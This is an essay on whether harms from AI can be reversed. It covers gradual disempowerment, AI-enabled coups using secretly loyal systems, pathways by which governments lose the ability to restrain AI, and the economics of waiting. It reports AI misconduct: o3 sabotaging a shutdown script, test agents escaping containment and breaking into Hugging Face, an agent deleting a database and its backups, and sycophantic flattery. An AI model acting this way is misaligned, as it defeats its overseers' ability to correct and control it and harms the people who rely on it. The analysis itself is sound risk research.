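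A company that keeps earlier versions of its models can usually undo an unchecked change by going back to one of them. The point of no return comes when the company no longer has a version it has good reason to trust, or when the research produces a dangerous model and a copy gets out. For governments it may come sooner. Barnett observes that few people can currently advance frontier AI, so a state that recruited them for a secret project would have trouble hiding it. If AI systems can do the research, recruitment would no longer reveal such a project, and rules that restrict human researchers would have much less effect. Companies may also have strong incentives to build such systems because a model that automates research looks less dangerous than one that can help make a weapon.

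### Growing dependence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control gradually, as people's influence over the main systems of society erodes, even without an escape, an attack or any single transformative advance in AI. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to consider what people want. If AI systems can do the same work more cheaply, each employer and government agency has a reason to switch to them, and people lose some bargaining power each time one does.

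*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version of this process. More capable AI leads to widespread use, which displaces people from paid work, and eventually people cannot afford basic necessities. Along the way, small disruptions accumulate and weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

There is some evidence of dependence on AI, though on a scale far short of a society that cannot function without it. In an AISI survey of 2,028 people in the United Kingdom, 33 per cent had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4 per cent did so daily. During one failure of a companion chatbot service, posts on an online user forum rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly number. Many people who posted during such failures described symptoms of withdrawal, such as anxiety and restlessness.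 AISI also examined more than 1,000 tools that connect AI agents to financial services, and found that new ones increasingly allowed agents to carry out transactions themselves. But people who post during a failure are not typical users, and the existence of a financial tool doesn't show how much anyone relies on it.

A country passes the point of no return when giving up AI would cause more hardship than its people could bear, or when they no longer have enough economic or political power to insist on it. That point is hard to date. A country could in principle stop using AI in any year, but stopping becomes harder as hospitals, businesses and armed forces reorganise around it. Barnett notes that investors are already building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and that people may come to oppose limits on systems that help them at work or keep them company.

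The argument is weakest where it assumes that people would let this happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume technological progress would continue uninterrupted while humans lose power. People who lose their jobs can still vote for many years, and governments could tax AI companies or pay citizens an income. Kulveit and colleagues also think the danger is avoidable, but only with international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new fundamental research. A country may fear that limiting its own use of AI would leave it behind others, so countries could continue on a path that none of them would choose. Much of this would happen in public, so outsiders could study it without waiting for a warning from inside an AI company.

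### Lock-in of power

AI could also concentrate power in the hands of a few people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. The argument concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Forethought's summary of the work names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt such a takeover.

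Forethought describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could use AI systems loyal only to them to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey. The head of an AI project could build systems, including autonomous military robots, with a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve the state until the coup. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI systems to themselves and use them to outplan and overpower everyone else.

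To be permanent, the new regime would also have to survive the forces that have made past institutions unstable. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists examples, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and social or technological changes that favoured new values. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can across most kinds of work, could weaken several of these forces. A computer can store a detailed description of a ruler's aims and copy it exactly, preserving the aims after the ruler dies. Human officials may change their minds or train successors who disagree with them, whereas AI officials might go on pursuing the stored aims.

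Finnveden and colleagues conclude in *AGI and lock-in*, a summary of their work, that institutions built on AGI could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim that this would be technologically feasible and treat its likelihood as a separate question. The idea had little detailed support before their work. In an earlier Cold Takes post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky described his own main discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy".

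A conventional coup can fail after it has begun because the new rulers still depend on people to run the power stations, repair equipment and enforce the law. The coup becomes irreversible when the rulers no longer need those people and no foreign country can overthrow them. If AI systems are secretly loyal to the people planning a coup, the last practical chance to prevent it may come earlier, before the armed forces start to rely on the systems. At that stage, the people best placed to discover the loyalty are those who can examine how the company trained the systems.

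The step from taking power to keeping it indefinitely has the least support. A regime in one country would face other countries with advanced AI, and its own AI systems would have to remain reliable in unforeseen circumstances. No experiment can show that an institution would last for a million years. The coup itself requires less speculation, and a regime need not last forever to permanently harm its victims.

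### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

On most of these routes, governments might still prevent the worst outcome by restricting AI development in time. *The Closing Window* is about how they could lose that ability. Barnett considers the ability intact if major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions should they come to see further development as an unacceptable risk.

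The restraint he has in mind is a plan that he and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2025. Countries would ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. They would also restrict research that undermined the limit and verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models. The plan focuses on training because training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, which are easier to find than the few needed to run one.

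Barnett calls the models that governments would need to prevent "catastrophically dangerous". The term covers models that could directly cause catastrophic harm, models that could substantially help to develop such models, and models that someone could modify to do either. A model that is harmless in its present form could therefore count as catastrophically dangerous.

Barnett identifies 15 pathways by which governments could lose the option of restraint. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible:

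| Pathway | What would happen | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Continued algorithmic progress | Better methods allow developers to train dangerous models with less computing | Almost impossible |
| New paradigms and inference scaling | A new kind of AI needs far less computing, or models become dangerous when users run them for longer | Almost impossible |
| Development of dangerous models | A developer trains one and cannot prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
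| Release of dangerous models | The public or a thief obtains the weights | Almost impossible |
| Release of autonomous models | A model finds computing power, copies itself and adapts to attempts to shut it down | Almost impossible |
| Failure to track existing chips | Smuggling, stockpiling and military secrecy hide too many chips | Difficult |
| Failure to track new chips | Chip production spreads beyond the few companies that now dominate it | Difficult |
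| Distributed training | Developers train one model across many small, unmonitored groups of chips | Difficult |
| Failure of research restrictions | Researchers keep finding methods that weaken the limit on training | Difficult |
| Dependence and public support | People rely on AI or expect great benefits from it, and oppose restraint | Difficult |
| Geopolitical change | AI development spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | Difficult |
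| Subversion of monitoring | Someone evades the checks on what chips are doing, or countries stop trusting the checks | Reversible |
| Company influence | AI companies use their wealth and political power to oppose restraint | Reversible |
| Refusal of verification | Major powers do not allow intrusive inspections | Reversible |
| Weak deterrence | Countries do not expect serious consequences for breaking the rules | Reversible |

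Barnett does not explain what separates one rating from another, but the five pathways he considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy and cannot easily withdraw. Chips and factories are physical objects that governments could find or control at great expense. Most of the pathways he considers reversible depend on political decisions, which can change. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deeply distrusting each other.

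Such judgements depend on estimates such as the rate of algorithmic progress. According to the studies Barnett cites, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. If a model takes 36,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take 4,000 after two years at the slower rate, and inspectors could still look for a facility of that size. At the faster rate it would take ten chips, and a limit based on computing would be close to useless. Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict research if they wanted restraint to last more than a few months.

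A pathway rated "reversible" can still lead to permanent harm. Barnett also marks which pathways could directly cause others, and eight of them could lead to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. Two of those eight, subverting monitoring and refusing verification, are among the four he considers reversible. If countries refused inspections for three years and then changed their minds, they could not undo what a developer had trained in the meantime.

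The ratings are the judgements of one author, who works at an institute that favours restraint. He reports no survey of other experts and gives no range of uncertainty for any rating. He is also not entirely consistent, since he rates the failure to track existing chips as difficult to reverse but writes elsewhere that widespread proliferation of AI hardware might be "effectively irreversible". He describes governments losing an option, which is a real loss but becomes a harm only if AI turns out to be dangerous enough that they would have used it. Someone who considers that unlikely could accept every rating and still see little reason to restrict AI now.

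Barnett believes that time to act is running out, because smuggling and legal sales are spreading chips to more places and companies continue to publish research on distributed training. For now, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make almost all the most advanced chips. He recommends that governments track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips and pursue diplomacy, especially between the United States and China. He also wants companies to report their models' abilities, safety incidents and hardware stocks, with protection for whistleblowers. These measures would not halt AI development, and in his view they would cost relatively little.

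But Barnett admits that his pathways have no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before it is trained, or how to measure whether it could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Governments might recognise a threshold only after crossing it, so he advises them to act early. The same uncertainty limits what an insider can credibly say. On Barnett's account, no employee can yet know that the point of no return is six months away. But an employee may still be able to report that the company has trained a model capable of automating its research, or that copies of the weights are missing, and an investigator can check either claim.

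## Reasons to think that AI harms can be corrected

Each of these routes leads to permanent harm only if people fail to stop it or repair the damage in time. Critics of the more alarming forecasts expect people to succeed, because AI spreads slowly, runs on equipment that people can switch off, and comes from companies that have withdrawn bad models before. They can also point out that the ozone layer is recovering, that many regimes have fallen, and that many things would have to go wrong together for the harm to be permanent.

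### AI spreads slowly

The best-known argument that society will have time to adapt to AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal technology" to mean a tool that can be as transformative as electricity, but that people can control without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs, and whose largest effects take decades to arrive.

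A new AI method has no effect on society until companies build products with it and people change how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now old, but earlier technologies also took time to have an effect. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. Adoption is even slower where errors can do serious harm. Epic, an American medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but then missed two-thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it could flag cases that doctors had already spotted.

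If harms build up gradually, people can respond to one before the next occurs. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices, and regulators responded by introducing circuit breakers that halt trading.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb damage and recover from it, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. A country that depends on keeping model weights secret has little protection if they leak, whereas defending the power grid helps against any attacker. They include whistleblower protection among the measures that would help however AI develops, so someone can accept their whole argument and still want insiders to speak up.

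Slow adoption does not protect against people who can do harm without it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the same institute in May 2026, that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change, so their case on misuse rests on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. They also write that adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months. Resilience can only do better than prevention if it is funded, and they call government efforts on it "underwhelming". Narayanan had been more optimistic about the world's readiness for catastrophic risks in a slide presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*, writing "We have work to do but we're on track."

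An AI company also adopts its own products unusually quickly, since it can use a new model for research the same day, with no customers to persuade. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in the 2025 essay, including that AI will diffuse slowly and that outside controls are enough when a system's own aims are wrong. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, adds that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not much like earlier technologies.

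Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed some of their views. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Two months later, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company develops and tests a model, had been "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. They now want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want much more investment in methods of controlling agents from outside.

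They also claim some support from the same events, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks, as one would expect if dangers grow gradually. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, draws nearly the opposite lesson. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in The Nation, quotes her doubt that there will be another warning as clear "before it's too late", since later agents may conceal more and companies may play down what they find. Counting known incidents can't settle the disagreement, because the count leaves out undetected ones and so tends to make AI systems look worse at hiding than they are.

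The argument from slow adoption applies best to growing dependence on AI, which happens through adoption and mostly in public. It also weakens the case that AI could lead to irreversible biological harm, because laboratories and suppliers of genetic material can screen orders whether or not the customer had help from AI. It barely applies to copied model weights or to AI research that people cannot check, since neither has to spread through society to become dangerous.

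### AI systems can be switched off

An AI system runs on chips in a building, and somebody has to pay for the electricity and cooling they need. If an operator cuts the power, the system stops, however clever it is. This is a good argument for a system confined to one site, though people sometimes dismiss it as naive. Training the largest models requires big, conspicuous facilities, and few firms run them.

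The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it safely. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) calls the practical effectiveness of this rule debatable.

The last resorts that Vermeer studied were meant for a system that had already spread around the world. Disconnecting one data centre might be enough if the weights have not yet been copied elsewhere, but once they have, there may be no list of the places where the system is running.

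A system might also interfere with the switch. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of simple problems and warned it that a script would shut its computer down partway through. Although the instructions told the model to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. This test doesn't show that a model could disable a physical circuit breaker. However, companies mostly stop their models with software, which is reliable only if the model cannot reach it, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

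Somebody also has to be willing to shut the system down. A company that switches off a research model for a day loses some time, but switching off a system that schedules a country's hospitals could kill patients, and an official with an uncertain warning might reasonably hesitate. The shutdown would also leave other developers' systems running. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese AI from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months. One country's decision to stop may therefore delay a dangerous ability by only a few months.

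The possibility of a shutdown is a strong reason to doubt that unchecked AI research inside one company must end badly, and a fair reason to doubt that a self-copying system could get started. But a shutdown cannot take back advice that a model has already given to someone planning a biological attack. In a lock-in, the people seizing power may own the data centres and therefore control whether they are shut down.

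### Companies withdraw faulty models

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users complained, and by 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so users had the faulty model for less than a week.

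OpenAI published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and people who tried it in a limited trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it relied on the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The rollback is usually cited as an example of quick repair, but it is also a small case of a company overruling insiders who had noticed a fault before release.

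Conditions for the repair were close to ideal because millions of people could see the fault, OpenAI had kept the earlier version, and the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Even so, restoring the old model could not undo anything people had done on the new one's advice.

A model is harder to withdraw when customers like it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

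Harms are harder still to correct when nobody is monitoring the AI. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI's monitors, which read its models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach if they had been running during the tests. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI has since disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour and announced a system for reporting such incidents. This is evidence that the company is correcting itself, though some of the pressure came from outside. The Nation reports that OpenAI confirmed one intrusion, into a widely used software repository, after independent researchers had uncovered it.

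A company can roll back to an earlier version of a model if that version is trustworthy. This mainly weakens the argument about people being unable to check AI research, and it doesn't help once outsiders have the weights.

### Societies have repaired technological damage

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were likely to damage the ozone layer. CFCs are stable enough to drift up to it intact, and there sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone.

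The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued to grow. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring. Nobody had predicted a loss of that size there. On 16 September 1987, before scientists had firmly established the cause of the Antarctic losses, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, when they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 1996. They also created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes.

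The Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals worked. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2022 that, if countries keep to current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

The repair will therefore have taken 92 years from the first warning. Slaper and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 1996, estimated how the delay would affect skin cancer rates. Without any treaty, the number of new cases a year would have quadrupled by 2100, and under the original 1987 terms it would have doubled. Even under the 1992 rules, it would peak at almost 10 per cent above normal around 2060, because skin cancer can take decades to develop. The ozone layer is recovering, but the harm is irreversible for the people who die of those cancers.

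The phase-out of CFCs is the best precedent for correcting a global technological harm, but some of its features would be hard to reproduce with AI. A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes. CFCs eventually break down on their own, whereas copies of a model last as long as people keep them. Atmospheric measurements can also reveal banned emissions, but no instrument can detect a secret copy of a model in this way. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

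The precedent counts most against the claims that harm from growing dependence on AI would be irreversible and that governments could never agree to restrain AI. The damage from dependence would probably be slow and measurable. The precedent offers little reassurance about a fast epidemic or stolen weights, because a response that takes 13 years to produce its first international limits would come far too late for either.

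### Regimes and values change

People who warn of lock-in are predicting something that has never happened. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz (2014) listed 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some time between 1946 and 2010, most of which had fallen by the end of that period. None of the 280 could count on lasting, although many gave way to another autocracy, so the fall of a regime did not always free the people who lived under it.

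The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The Scope of Longtermism* (2021) that the effects of most actions fade over time or become impossible to predict, so people can rarely steer the distant future. He allows exceptions, such as tracking asteroids that might hit the Earth. Some research in economic history supports his view. Many studies report that events centuries ago still shape the places where they occurred, but the economist Morgan Kelly, in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), found that a good number of these results could be statistical illusions, caused by neighbouring places resembling one another.

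The reply is that AI could remove the reasons why regimes fall. The economist Bryan Caplan made a version of this argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He thought that the most brutal regimes of the twentieth century had softened largely because their founders died and their successors believed less strongly, and he worried that new technology might prevent this. He still estimated only a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand.

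The disagreement can be put in terms of a regime's chance of falling in any given year. Suppose the chance is 2 per cent. The regime lasts 50 years on average, and its chance of surviving for a thousand years is

$$0.98^{1000} \approx 0.000000002$$

or about one in 600 million. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the same calculation would give 37 per cent. Historical averages cannot tell us whether AI would reduce the rate that far, because every regime in the data relied on people who could grow old, change their minds or refuse an order.

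This scepticism is a good reason to doubt confident claims that a regime would last millions of years. A coup is still a danger, as are several decades of dictatorship after it. The history of regimes is also not evidence about whether the harm from copied weights or a released pathogen can be reversed.

### Catastrophes require many steps

A long chain of events is less likely than any of its links. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith applied this to loss of control in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 from six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

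1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically at a high level: 65 per cent.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80 per cent.
3. Systems that would not seek power against their developers' wishes are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive anyway: 40 per cent.
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage: 65 per cent.
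5. They end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity: 40 per cent.
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5 per cent. People would also have a chance to intervene at several of these steps, and stopping the process at any one of them would be enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting a probability on AI catastrophe at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but there is no comparable record for AI, and forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They compare the risk of AI pursuing the wrong aims to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either zero or one, and further measurements settled which. On this view, research may show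 that the AI risk is zero, so governments should pay for that research before they act on an estimate. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises the press more generally for treating AI developers' estimates as expert knowledge without asking where they come from. Its example is Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent.

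Breaking a scenario into steps can also make it look less likely than it is. Commenting on Carlsmith's work in 2021, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that the estimate was too low, partly because people forget how much the earlier steps should raise their estimates for the later ones. The estimate also changes with events. If someone now considers the first two steps certain and keeps the same probabilities for the other four, it rises from 5 to about 10 per cent. Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to more than 10 per cent by 2022.

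The total risk of catastrophe can also be higher than the risk from any one chain of events. If six independent chains each had a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 26 per cent. Real chains share causes, such as careless companies, so the true total would probably be lower.

The many-steps argument is strongest against predictions of loss of control and permanent lock-in, which require the most steps. It is very weak against the claim that published weights cannot be recalled, because publishing weights is a single step that companies have already taken many times.

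### When correction would fail

The same arithmetic applies to recovery. To correct a harm, people have to notice it, agree to act and still have the means to do so. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all three is 51 per cent.

People are likely to miss a harm that develops inside a company, particularly if the company has not switched on its monitors. They may also miss a harm that looks like success. When an office replaces a few clerks with software that does the job well, there is no incident to report, even if a thousand other offices have already done the same. A secret loyalty built into a military system might go unnoticed as long as its owner gives only ordinary orders.

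Corrections take longer when more people have to agree to them. OpenAI could restore an old version of GPT-4o in about a day because it needed nobody's permission. If only many governments acting together can correct a harm, it would have to develop slowly enough for them to negotiate. The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union regulated nuclear weapons while they were rivals. It also reports that more than 1,300 executives, researchers and engineers, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. But such an effort still faces major obstacles, and governments would first have to agree that there is a problem.

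Sometimes the event that causes a harm also destroys the means of repairing it. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and ended up deleting a company's database and all its backups. The company had kept the backups where the agent could delete them.

The means of correcting a harm can also disappear gradually. If an electricity company hands its control room over to AI, it can reverse that decision as long as it employs engineers who can run the grid themselves. It loses that ability when the last of them retires, which may be years before anything goes wrong.

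## How irreversibility changes the choice between acting now and waiting

When harm is easy to undo, people can find out whether an AI system is dangerous by using it and withdrawing it if things go badly. But irreversible harm may far outweigh the value of what they learn, so it can make sense to hold back even a system that is probably safe. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, first for wild land and the climate, and more recently for AI.

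Below, "waiting" means holding back a system while people learn more about it, except in one example about the climate. It doesn't mean a regulator waiting for more evidence before restricting a system, since that lets the company go ahead with the risky step.

### Where option value comes from

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher used the example of a redwood forest to show that officials who weigh logging as though they will never learn anything more will log too often. To correct for this, officials should count losing the option to keep the forest as a cost of logging. In the same year, the French economist Claude Henry similarly showed that planners who take the common shortcut of replacing uncertain outcomes with their average choose irreversible projects too readily.

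Option value exists even for officials who care only about average results, because it comes from the chance of learning something that would change their decision. If they expect to learn nothing, or would log the forest whatever they learned, keeping the choice open has no value to them.

### A two-period example

Suppose a company has an AI system that would produce 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous. The company can deploy it now, or wait one period, find out for certain whether it is dangerous, and deploy it only if it is safe.

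If people can reverse the harm, putting things right costs 20, and the company withdraws the system after the first period. A safe system produces 20 over the two periods, while a dangerous one produces 10 and costs 20. Deploying now is therefore worth

$$0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times (10 - 20) = 17$$

Waiting gives up the first period's benefit. It is worth 10 if the system is safe and nothing if it is dangerous, which averages 9, so the company should deploy now.

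If the harm is permanent, it costs 200, because the damage goes on long after anyone switches the system off. Withdrawing the system would achieve nothing, so the company keeps the benefit of both periods, and deploying now is worth

$$20 - 0.1 \times 200 = 0$$

Waiting is still worth 9, because a company that waits never deploys a dangerous system. The company should now wait, even though the system is 90 per cent likely to be safe.

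The same method gives the probability of danger, $p$, above which waiting is better. For the reversible harm, the two choices are equally good when

$$20 - 30p = 10 - 10p$$

which gives 50 per cent. For the permanent harm, they are equally good when

$$20 - 200p = 10 - 10p$$

which gives 10/190, or about 5.3 per cent.

The threshold falls because permanence makes the loss ten times as large. If a permanent harm caused a total loss of only 20, deploying now would be better unless the danger were certain. Someone who warns of an irreversible harm therefore still has to say how large it would be.

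So far, waiting has revealed the danger for certain, which is generous. Suppose instead that it reveals a real danger only with probability $q$, and that the company deploys the system in the second period unless it has learned of one. A danger that stays hidden then costs 200 and brings a benefit of 10, a net loss of 190. Waiting is worth

$$9 - 0.1 \times 190 \times (1 - q) = 9 - 19(1 - q)$$

This is positive only if $q$ is above about 53 per cent. Below that, a company that has heard nothing after one period would do better never to deploy the system, and the pause gains it nothing.

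Insiders can make the information more likely to arrive. Suppose outside researchers and inspectors would discover a real danger 40 per cent of the time, which is too seldom for a pause to be worth anything. If employees with access to the company's test results can also speak, and the chance rises to 80 per cent, the pause is worth 5.2 units. But if the chance rises only from 20 to 50 per cent, the pause is still worth nothing. The value of an insider's knowledge therefore depends partly on what other people can find out, and partly on how much a given warning should change the estimate of danger.

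The example also assumes that the person who learns of the danger is the one who decides. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that those best placed to learn about a technology's harms, such as scientists and private laboratories, often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little reason to report their beliefs truthfully. A company may therefore know of a danger while the regulator still has little chance of learning about it.

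### When the prospect of learning calls for more care

The choice in the example is all or nothing. When people can choose how far to go, the prospect of learning more does not always favour caution. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein set out a general condition based on how much a slightly larger first step would add to future welfare, and how that amount varies with what people come to believe. If the relationship curves one way, the prospect of better information later calls for a smaller first step now. If it curves the other way, a larger step is better, and if it does not curve consistently in either direction, there is no general answer. For example, a company that expects to have an excellent safety test next month may reasonably take a little more risk today if it can still correct its course then.

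In the 1990s, Charles Kolstad applied this kind of reasoning to climate change and described two irreversibilities that favor opposite choices. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a power company that builds expensive equipment to cut emissions cannot recover its money if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. Kolstad also showed that the persistence of the gases calls for extra caution only if people might later want to remove more gas from the air than they emit, because an irreversible step matters to today's decision only if people might want to undo it.

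The choice also depends on how quickly people can learn about the danger. In a climate example from *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), delaying emission cuts can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early cuts are better if scientists learn slowly and the climate could tip quickly. For AI, the same reasoning supports early restraint most strongly when a danger would develop faster than anyone could learn about it.

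Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich asked in 2000 whether the prospect of better science should make society more careful in the meantime. They found that the answer depends on people's attitudes to risk. Better knowledge will help people respond later, which makes care now seem less urgent, but an uncertain future also gives them a reason to hold something in reserve. The prospect of better science justifies more care now only if prudence, the tendency to save more when the future is uncertain, is more than twice as strong as aversion to risk. In a commonly used form of the model, this requires relative risk aversion, a standard measure of dislike of risk, to be below one, but many estimates are higher.

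Arrow and Fisher's results still hold, but these results mean that expecting to know more later is not enough reason by itself to hold back. The argument for waiting is strongest when the step is all or nothing, the loss would be large and lasting, and people can learn about the danger without taking the step.

### Models of AI adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the idea to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, and some of the sectors that have adopted it by then cannot switch back. One of their examples is secondary education, where schools might find it impossible to stop using language models even after learning that the models harm students. A disaster does more damage when the technology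 is more capable.

In this model, society learns about the risk simply by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, an average of 20 years before a disaster would appear, and a 50 per cent chance that a sector using the technology cannot abandon it. The estimated chance that the technology is disastrous then falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40. The best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption takes about 40 years.

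If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The better technology spreads more slowly because, in this model, the damage grows with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman discount future gains and losses at 4 per cent a year. A permanent loss that starts at one unit a year is therefore equivalent to losing about 71 units today if it grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and 500 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. But a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous benefits that still come afterwards.

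These dates should not guide policy directly. The 60-year result depends heavily on a growth rate very close to the discount rate, and the effect reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and say that the key quantities are hugely uncertain. Their finding that companies adopt the technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage is less sensitive to the numbers. To correct this, they suggest taxing the technology's use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

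Joshua Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that time alone does not reveal the danger, because some harms appear only in use. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a trial but change how people behave once millions use it. In his model, wider adoption makes people more likely to notice a harm.

Suppose, in the two-period example, that only use reveals the danger, the harm is reversible, and the system is 60 per cent likely to be dangerous. Deploying it for one period loses 2 units on average. But there is a 40 per cent chance that the system proves safe and earns another 10 in the second period, so deploying it is worth 2 on average over both periods. A company that waited would learn nothing and gain nothing. It can therefore be worth trying even a system that is probably harmful, provided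 that people can undo the harm.

When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that a partial start can be best. Suppose that, over two periods, using a technology everywhere brings 10 units of benefit a period, with a 10 per cent chance that it also does 100 units of damage a period, and that no one who adopts it can give it up. Adopting it everywhere from the start is worth zero on average, the same as never adopting it. If half the economy adopts it first, there is an even chance of discovering any harm before the other half adopts it. Starting this way, and extending the technology to the rest in the second period unless harm appears, is worth 2.25 units on average.

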